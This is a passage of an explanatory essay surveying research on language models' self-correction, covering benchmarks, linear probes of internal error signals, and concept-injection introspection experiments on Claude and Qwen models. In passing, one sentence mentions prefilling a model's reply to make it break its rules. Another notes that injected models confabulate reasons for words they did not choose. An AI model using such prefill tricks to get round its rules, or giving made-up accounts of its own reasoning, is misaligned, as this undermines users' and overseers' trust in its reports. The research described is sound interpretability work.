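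GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Llama-2's maths score after one review ranged from 43.5 to 58.0 per cent, depending on the wording of the review request. A model that compared its answer with a reliable standard should be less sensitive to the wording.

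Solving problems again from scratch worked better than criticising answers. Having GPT-3.5 solve each maths problem nine times and taking the most common answer raised its score from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent. Having copies of the model debate their answers, with the same number of responses, produced a score of 83.0 per cent. A majority vote improves accuracy without requiring the model to detect an error in any answer.

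### When accuracy falls although the model notices errors

A model can lower its score by revising and still be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts the two kinds of change separately. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

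Δ = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*.

If *R* is 35 per cent and *H* is 5 per cent, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 15 percentage points. A model that starts at 95 per cent loses 3 points, because so many of its answers are already right that it spoils more than it fixes.

Zhang tested how well 29 openly available models revised their answers without feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points on the reading questions, but it changed 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and only 5.4 per cent of its right ones. A habit of writing "Wait" regardless of the answer would have affected right and wrong answers equally. The model's changes must therefore have depended on something related to correctness, though this could have been only a confidence signal.

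Even a large gain in accuracy may not show that a model detected its own errors. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on the maths problems, while changing 19.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, but it may have benefited only from a second attempt at the calculation. In a separate comparison of five instructions for revising the reading answers, average accuracy fell under all five, and more forceful instructions to switch led to more spoiled answers than fixed ones.

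Kumaran and colleagues used trivia questions, which a model cannot answer by recalculating something in its input. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5 per cent correctly. The researchers then showed it each answer again and had it mark the answer right or wrong with a single letter. It rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers and 2 per cent of its right ones.

This is better evidence of a stored standard than the arithmetic results. The model could reply with only one letter, so it couldn't work through the problem in writing, and the difference between the two rejection rates rules out a mere habit of apologising. The model had always written its most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause its mistakes. The probability of the answer's tokens didn't predict which wrong answers the model would reject, but its earlier confidence rating did.

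The researchers compare this to recognising that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one. The model changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about 28 to 40 per cent of its new answers were right. It apparently did not need the right answer to reject a wrong one, perhaps because the wrong answer conflicted with facts it had learned. It was also better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced, even plausible ones. This is to be expected if the gaps in its knowledge that led to an error also make the error hard to recognise.

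### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. This working often contains phrases such as "Wait, let me check." Developers typically train these models by rewarding correct final answers, so a model that corrects itself without feedback may have learned to do so from extensive feedback during training.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked each possible answer in the working, and the researchers treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer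 made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures understate self-correction because a model that starts with a right answer has nothing to correct, and because the count leaves out any error a model fixes before giving its first answer. The eight models also include none of the strongest models of 2026. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what we would expect if they reflected because they had noticed an error.

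Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions containing different numbers of reflections. The models trained on the most reflections scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the fewest. They gained nearly all of this by getting the first answer right more often, and later corrections added only 0.3 points.

Other researchers have found that models sometimes appear to check their work without correcting their mistakes. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them, and all five corrections were to formatting. The model QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from fake ones, in which a model rewords its solution but keeps reasoning from the same mistake. True corrections made up 67.1 per cent of models' responses to errors in their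 first solution to a problem. In later solutions to the same problem, 64.2 per cent of responses to errors were fake corrections, and in another 31.1 per cent the model kept or defended the error.

A fluent admission of error is also poor evidence that a model has detected one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines how six leading models judge authors' ages and explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 contained some form of the word "stereotype". Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

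When reasoning models correct errors, they often seem to do it by solving the problem again. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, asked models to judge whether a piece of working was correct and told them not to solve the problem themselves. The models tended to solve it anyway, until the researchers forced them to begin with a sentence about judging the working. They were then much worse at spotting incorrect working than at solving the same problems from scratch. If they had a ready standard for the right answer, judging should have been the easier task.

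A model can also fix errors that it does not report. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. One Claude model detected only 10 per cent of its maths errors, but repeated rounds of reflection raised its success to 61 per cent. The strongest of the three models tested made only 30 errors and corrected about five of them (17 per cent), the smallest share of the three, perhaps because its errors were harder to correct.

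### The same error in a user's message and in the model's own reply

A model that leaves an error in place might be unable to recognise it, or might be able to recognise it but carry on without correcting it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, a user's message contained the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there.

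Tsui used 286 trivial questions with answers such as 1 + 1 = 3, 1,313 school maths solutions with a deliberate mistake, and 448 solutions in which a model had made a genuine mistake. The table shows how often, on average, 14 non-reasoning models reached the right answer.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | Deliberate mistakes | Genuine mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
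| Model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own reply, with "Wait" added | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines a model's **blind spot** as 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message). The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The models corrected the same mistakes in a user's message, so they could do the arithmetic.

This comparison shows a difference in the models' disposition to re-examine an answer, but it doesn't show whether they had already detected the errors in their own replies. A reply that reads "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model can stop there, as it does in Tsui's example. A user's message requires a response, which gives the model room to solve the problem again. Adding "Wait" has much the same effect, because the model has to write something after it.

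The effects of training support this interpretation. Most examples in the usual training sets for non-reasoning models contain no words such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples in two sets generated by reasoning models contain between 30 and 170. Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples and reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, so they can hardly have improved its arithmetic. They seem to have taught it to recheck what it had written. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply.

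This is compatible with how rarely reasoning models overturn their own answers, because Tsui inserted mistakes that the models would often not have made themselves. Tsui also took mistakes that two or three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Changing who seemed to have made the mistake helped little, presumably because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise it, like the person who misremembers which key goes with the letter H.

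Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship because moving the error changes its place in the conversation as well as its apparent author.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. When the fixes appeared in a user's message, a fix that passed software tests had a 99 per cent chance of being rated higher than one that failed. The chance fell to 92 per cent when the model had written the fix in its previous reply, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply.

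The position of an answer can therefore affect how a model judges it, as well as how likely the model is to correct it unprompted. This effect is much smaller than the one Tsui found, which suggests that most of the blind spot comes from models not stopping to check. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently help. The model's ratings rose most for failing code, where detecting errors is most important.

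### What a test would have to hide or vary

An experimenter can test whether a model writes "Wait" merely as a learned phrase by including right answers. If the model writes it as often after the right answer, 408, as after the wrong one, 418, the phrase carries no information about the error. To test whether the model relies on how likely the text looks, the experimenter can write the right answer in an unusual form, such as the Roman numerals CDVIII. The model should reject this answer if it reacts to unlikely text and accept it if it compares values.

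In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received a message about another model's advice, and chose again. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". With its first answer hidden, the model had nothing to check and could only answer the question again, so a change of answer in that condition is not evidence that it found a mistake.

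The researchers also gave the model the easy task of picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its right answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned 74.5 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of the right answers it was shown, so it was not just copying the answer in its earlier reply. However, the experiment does not show that the model used anything it had worked out before, because it could easily have solved the problem again.

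The experimenter could also improve the test by comparing random slips with mistakes that the model itself rated most likely to be right, and by requiring an immediate verdict without written working. The table shows what each route predicts for 17 × 24.

| Route | 408 written as CDVIII | 418, when the model favoured 418 | 418, when the model favoured 408, with no room for working |
|---|---|---|---|
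| Earlier state | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Solving afresh in writing | Accepts | Rejects if the new working is right | Cannot tell |
| Unlikely text | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Learned phrase | Same rate throughout | Same rate throughout | Same rate throughout |

The hardest possibilities to tell apart are that the model used an earlier state and that it silently recalculated. A model may be able to work out 17 × 24 again without writing anything, and it would then reject 418 as quickly as if it had used an earlier result. Hiding the question would not help, because deleting its text also deletes the states that the model formed from it. The experimenter would have to keep the text the same, change the state at the equals sign so that it favoured, for example, 398, and see whether the model then rejected 408.

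## Error signals inside neural networks

A model that has just written 17 × 24 = 418 may contain some internal sign of the mistake even if it never corrects the answer. Researchers have found many internal states that predict a model's errors. It is harder to show that the model uses these states, or that any of them contains the right answer.

### How a probe works

A language model's internal state at one token is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the state is (*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ), the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right is

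*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Suppose the state has only two numbers, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant *b* is −1. For the state (2, 1), the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent. For the state (1, 2), the total is −1.5 and the probability is 18 per cent. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form to test whether a model registers which options are correct as it reads a multiple-choice question.

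Researchers find the probe's weights by training it on answers they have already marked right or wrong, so the probe learns from labels that the model doesn't have. If the probe succeeds, the model's internal state contains information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but the model may never combine the numbers in that state the way the probe does. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is not obvious what to infer from a probe's success.

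Most researchers score these probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Predicting errors from activations

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four small Mistral and Llama models, using ten sets of questions. The results depended on which token's state the probes read. For example, when a model wrote "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the state at "Hartford" was more informative than the state at the end of the response. The table shows AUC scores for one Mistral model, including scores for two methods that use only the model's outputs.

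| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores for the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal at the end of the question came before the model had written anything, so it cannot have registered an error. It was a forecast, like a monkey's choice to decline a memory test before seeing it. The score was higher at the answer, so the model's state there contained information that the forecast lacked.

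The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one set of questions usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than the model's own token scores. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several specialised ways of encoding whether an answer is true rather than a universal one.

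They also had each model answer every trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers well, with AUC scores of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at identifying questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer, with scores of 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this if a model has little internal sign of a mistake it makes consistently, like the person who has misremembered which key to press.

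Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied the method to six models that write out their reasoning at length. They split the reasoning wherever a model changed course with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and used another model to check whether the answer in each part was right. Their probe was a small two-layer network, though a linear probe often did just as well. Most of the probes scored above 0.7, and one trained on a 32-billion-parameter model scored over 0.9 on competition maths. The probabilities were also fairly accurate. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers rated 80 per cent likely to be right usually were.

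Transfer was again uneven. For one Llama-based model, a probe trained on school maths scored 0.82 on new problems of the same kind and 0.80 on a harder set, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on new logic puzzles. Oddly, it scored 0.81 on competition maths, about as well as a probe trained on competition maths, so what it had learned was evidently not specific to logic.

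Zhang and colleagues then stopped the models once a probe rated an answer as likely enough to be right. This shortened the models' responses by up to 24 per cent without reducing their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but make poor use of that information. This would help explain why reasoning models so often keep checking answers they never change.

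### Questions that are simply hard

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with these results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 10 |
| Hard questions | 30 | 70 |

A probe that detects only a question's difficulty will predict that every answer to an easy question is right and every answer to a hard one is wrong. It will classify 90 of the easy answers and 70 of the hard ones correctly, or 80 per cent of the total. Its AUC will be about 0.81, close to the scores of Orgad's probes on trivia. But within each group its AUC will be 0.5, because it cannot distinguish the 10 wrong answers to easy questions from the 90 right ones, or the 30 right answers to hard questions from the 70 wrong ones.

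Knowing which questions are difficult can still help a model. A student who knows she is bad at geometry has good reason to check her geometry answers first. But she doesn't know which of them are wrong, and she could have given the same warning before the exam. A signal of difficulty is therefore only a confidence signal.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that nearly all the studies reporting that hidden states predict success failed to control for problem difficulty, which researchers can also read from a model's activations. In one study that compared attempts at the same problem, the readings for right and wrong attempts differed by as little as 0.13 standard deviations. If the readings follow bell curves, this gives an AUC of only about 0.54.

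Other properties can confound a probe in the same way. If the test combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, then "right" and "old" are almost the same label, and a probe might only detect that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by adding obscure questions about old events, which the model often gets wrong. It also compares each probe with a simple classifier that uses only features of the question, such as length, topic and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier.

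The appearance of an answer can also reveal that it is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models that had to write the conclusions of logical arguments. A classifier that used ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the internal probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so many of the errors were visible in the text. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the models had an internal error signal, though the comparison doesn't rule one out.

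Some probes survive tests of this kind. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, on 444 programming tasks, a probe could predict whether a model's program would pass its tests even after the researchers had removed the linear effect of prompt length. But a short prompt can pose a hard problem, and the model had not yet written any code, so the probe may have detected the difficulty of the task rather than an error. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for how far a model has got through its reasoning. Shuffling the labels among states at the same point lowered the probes' average AUC by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the original probes must have used information besides position.

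### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Orgad and colleagues held question difficulty constant by having the probe choose among a model's 30 answers to the same question. On questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, choosing the answer with the highest rating raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. A probe that detected only difficulty would have given all 30 answers the same rating. Compared with the AUC scores, this is better evidence that the states contain information about the answer itself, although the right answers may also have looked different from the wrong ones.

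*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how even this comparison can mislead. It studies a model that passes its text repeatedly through the same layers, using a probe to read the model's internal states before it gives an answer. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe rated the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time, compared with only 52 per cent for the model's token probabilities and features of the question.

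In a second set of 237 pairs, however, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the response than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier, but in only 52 per cent of the rest. It may simply have detected that the model was about to commit to an answer. Because wrong answers tended to come earlier, that signal could have helped the probe identify them even if it detected nothing about their content.

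### What makes a state a representation

Even a probe that reads correctness and nothing else would leave open whether the state represents anything for the model. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the example of a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might explain that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires the model to have a state that represents parts of speech and that is wrong about this word. Harding proposes three criteria for such a state:

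1. **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

An intervention can test the second criterion. A model that has just read "People" will probably continue with "are", but if researchers change the state that marks the word as plural, the model should become more likely to write "is". Baker and colleagues add that one part of a system cannot use information held in another if the information cannot reach it in time or in a suitable form. A probe can still read such information.

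*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, arguing that neither representing something correctly nor misrepresenting it explains a system's behaviour by itself. Allen's argument still needs the criterion, because the argument is about states that can be wrong.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets a higher standard for states that resemble beliefs, with four criteria. The states should be accurate on questions we expect the model to answer correctly. They should be coherent, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false. They should be uniform, so researchers can read them the same way for statements about cities, numbers and people. Finally, the model should use them as beliefs when it produces text. A state can meet each criterion to a greater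 or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein found an early failure to meet the standard of coherence when they tested probes that earlier researchers had trained to distinguish true sentences from false ones. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the sentences included negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes had apparently learned something that accompanied truth in simple sentences.

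### Does the model use its error signal?

An error signal and a standard of correctness contain different information. An error signal might indicate only that 418 is probably wrong, whereas a standard would contain the correct answer, 408, or something from which the model could recover it.

The best evidence that a model uses an error signal comes from interventions in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B. When they scrambled the answer before showing it to the model again, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09, on a scale where zero means no ability. They then intervened on individual states and concluded that the state at the line break after the answer was sufficient for error detection but not necessary, because the state at the answer's last token carried the same signal.

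Removing the state at the answer's last token severely disrupted detection in the model's early and middle layers but had little effect by layer 30. The researchers caution that this state mixes the answer with any evaluation of it, so the evaluation is easier to distinguish at the line break. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave similar results. The state at the line break also predicted which of Qwen's wrong answers the model would manage to correct, with an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.568 for a baseline that used only the model's behaviour.

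This signal therefore meets Harding's first two criteria reasonably well. It could plausibly misrepresent an answer too. If an experimenter copied the line-break state from a wrong answer into the model's processing of a right one, and the model then rejected the right answer, the model would have acted on a state that misrepresented the answer. The signal is only partly uniform. Error detection transferred between tasks, but the patterns that predicted whether the model could correct an answer were almost unrelated across tasks.

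Other signals predict errors but have little demonstrated effect. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that predicted errors with an AUC of 0.787, while a classifier that read only the text scored 0.590. In 65 per cent of its wrong solutions, the model expressed high confidence although the probe rated an error as likely. The researchers subtracted the direction associated with errors from the model's activations to try to improve its reasoning. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and stronger interventions made the smaller model worse.

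This is weaker evidence against an error signal than it seems, because removing such a signal wouldn't necessarily correct the model's errors, even if the model relies on it. To test whether a model uses the signal to detect errors, researchers should measure whether the intervention changes what the model says about its answer, rather than whether it improves the answer.

In other experiments, researchers read the signal and acted on it themselves. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a predictor to decide when to prompt a model to check its working. On school maths problems, prompting the model every time with "Hmm" reduced accuracy by 36 points, while doing so only when the predictor expected an error reduced it by 0.6 points. With another prompt, the model corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the predictor had flagged, but made 14 right ones wrong. The predictor was useful,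 but it was the researchers' tool for detecting errors, not part of the model.

A model can respond to uncertainty once it appears in the text. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four models' stated confidence rarely reflected their errors as they made them. But inserting different confidence ratings after a wrong step affected how the models continued.

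### Reading the right answer

To find a standard, researchers need a state that contains the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Orgad's probe doesn't quite provide this, because it could pick the right answer from a list by rating each candidate separately, without a representation of the right answer to compare them with.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes probes trained on a Qwen model that had to recognise hazardous cases in a safety-critical task. The probes distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, far better than the model's own answers did. Since the model's task was to make this same distinction, its internal state contained information that amounts to the right answer. The researchers tried four ways of getting the model to act on this information, but at best corrected a minority of its errors, and they did not establish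 that the model used it.

The right answer has more effect in some models that process both images and text. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that such models often have information about the number of objects in an image even when they miscount. The researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the count and pushed the model's state along it. Moderate pushes improved the model's answers, while random pushes only made them worse. The count therefore has some influence on the model's answers. To serve as a standard for detecting errors, it would also have to influence the model's verdict on an answer it had already given, which the researchers did not measure.

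There is also a practical reason to doubt many claims about use. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that probes often read a model's last layer, after the model has done the main work of choosing its next token. Zhang and colleagues read this layer. Information that appears there might still influence later tokens, but it comes too late to influence the current one.

### A word forced into the model's answer

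Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment testing whether a model uses its earlier states when it judges its own output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

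They could have worked this out from the text, because "bread" is a strange response to an unrelated sentence. But they might also have compared "bread" with what they had been about to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey altered the models' earlier activations without changing the text, using a technique called **concept injection**:

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to respond to "Tell me about bread".
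2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words, leaving a pattern that corresponds to bread.
3. Add this pattern to the model's activations as it reads the original sentence, before the forced answer.
4. Ask whether the model meant to say "bread".

Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word. The table compares the main conditions for Claude Opus 4.1.

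| Injected concept | Position of the injection | Claims that the word was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Typical response |
| The forced word | Before the forced answer | Clearly fewer |
| A random other word | Before the forced answer | No comparable reduction |
| The forced word | After the forced answer | No comparable reduction |

The text was the same in all these conditions, so the change in the model's reports must have come from the altered activations. Neither injecting random words nor injecting "bread" later was enough to produce this change, so it cannot be explained by interference alone or by the concept of bread merely being active when the model was questioned. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the injection had not overwritten it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models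 showed smaller ones.

The typists in Logan and Crump's experiment accepted blame for errors that the computer had inserted. Claude, by contrast, normally disowned a word inserted into its own reply, but it accepted the word more often when researchers had altered its earlier internal states to match it.

The experiment also demonstrates a kind of misrepresentation. The injection made the model's state favour a word it would not otherwise have chosen, and the model then wrongly claimed to have meant it. Sometimes it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. So its report depended on its internal state but misdescribed where the word came from.

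### How much the forced-word test shows

The model may not have looked up anything as definite as an intention. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities, from working out afresh what it would have said to consulting a stored prediction of its next word. An injection could affect a process anywhere in that range. For instance, if the pattern for bread made the sentence seem to be about baking, "bread" would look like a sensible response even if the model recalculated everything. The copying test doesn't exclude this, because someone can copy a sentence exactly and still misunderstand its subject.

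Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which part of the network compares the word in the reply with the word that earlier states had predicted. Such a comparison would be useful in training, because people sometimes write part of a model's reply themselves to get it to break its rules. The mechanism would be a comparator with an internal standard, but it might do only this one job. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1, whereas the layer that worked best in Lindsey's other tests, about two-thirds of the way through, was not effective here.

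The standard also concerns the model's own output. The question was which word came to mind, so "bread" could be unintended but not incorrect. The model may have represented what it was going to say without representing anything about the world, much as a person who presses the wrong key compares the keypress with the one she had planned. The experimenter, not the model, also caused the slip.

Lindsey's experiments also have practical limitations. They used only one or a few wordings of each request, and the injected patterns may represent something slightly different in the model from what the researcher intended. Injection also creates a situation that models never encounter in training. The models tested were current in 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

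### Models that report injected concepts

In a second test, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

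To test whether injections just make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to have detected something because this let it talk about the concept. When the request invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected injections on 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random patterns were harder to detect, and the model detected only 9 out of 100 even at higher strength.

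The model may have a mechanism that reacts when its activations are unusual for the context. This could be enough to detect an injection, and the injected concept would then influence what the model said next, as injected concepts generally do. The mechanism would need a standard of what is normal, but that standard would describe the model's activity, not the world. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up to this test, grades detecting an injection separately from identifying the concept.

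Researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar ability in an openly available model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model's processing of earlier text. The model normally denied that anything had happened, and detected only 0.3 per cent of the injections. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it detected 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had simply encouraged the model to say yes, false alarms should have risen substantially too.

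The Qwen model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the document. Perfect answers would carry about 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in the model's middle layers that faded towards the final layers, which may explain why the model usually denied the injections. These results support the broader claim that models can register changes to their earlier states, but the test differs from asking a model whether it meant to say a forced word.

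### How to test for a detached standard

A more decisive experiment would both read the right answer and alter it. The experimenter would first find questions that a model gets wrong even though a probe can read the right answer from its activations. The probe should be trained on other questions and should outperform classifiers that use only the question's difficulty or the answer's appearance. The experimenter would then replace the right answer in the model's state with a different one, show the model an answer and ask for an immediate verdict. If the model judges answers against this state, it should respond as follows for 17 × 24.

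| Answer favoured by the state | Verdict on 418 | Verdict on 408 |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (unaltered) | Wrong | Right |
| 418 | Right | Wrong |
| 398 | Wrong | Wrong |

The important prediction is the reversal between the first two rows. Lowering the model's general confidence should make it more likely to reject both answers, and raising it should make it more likely to accept both, so neither change can make the model accept 418 while rejecting 408. As a control, the experimenter could make a random change of the same size, which should not produce the reversal.

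Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might silently recalculate the product without using the altered state. Factual questions would reduce this problem and test detachment better, because the right answer would have to come from what the model learned in training. But the model could retrieve the fact again, so the experimenter might have to alter the stored fact itself.

Several experiments have carried out parts of this test. Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's ability to detect its errors by altering its internal states, but the states they identified carry an evaluation of the answer, which need not include the right answer. The researchers who studied counting read and altered something close to the right answer, but measured the effect on the model's count. Lindsey altered what the model had apparently been about to say, which shifted its report of an error in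 the predicted direction. This experiment comes closest to the logic of the test, but the forced word had no factually correct alternative.

### Consciousness

A model could pass this test without having any experience of being wrong. Some theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On these theories, evidence that a model represents its own states would be evidence that it meets a necessary condition for consciousness, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence of such representations. Other theories hold that consciousness depends on biology, which would make a mechanism for checking outputs irrelevant to whether a model is conscious, however well it worked.

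The answer also depends on what one means by consciousness. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is information that a system can use in reasoning, speech and deliberate action. Lindsey writes that the results arguably provide some evidence of access consciousness in language models but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness.

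A defender of machine consciousness could point out that we also rely on reports when we judge whether other people are conscious, and that some of Claude's reports depend on the states they describe. A sceptic could reply that the models learned to talk about inner life from human writing. For example, when Claude described an injected thought as unusually intense, Lindsey could verify that a concept had been injected, and which one, but not that the model had felt anything.
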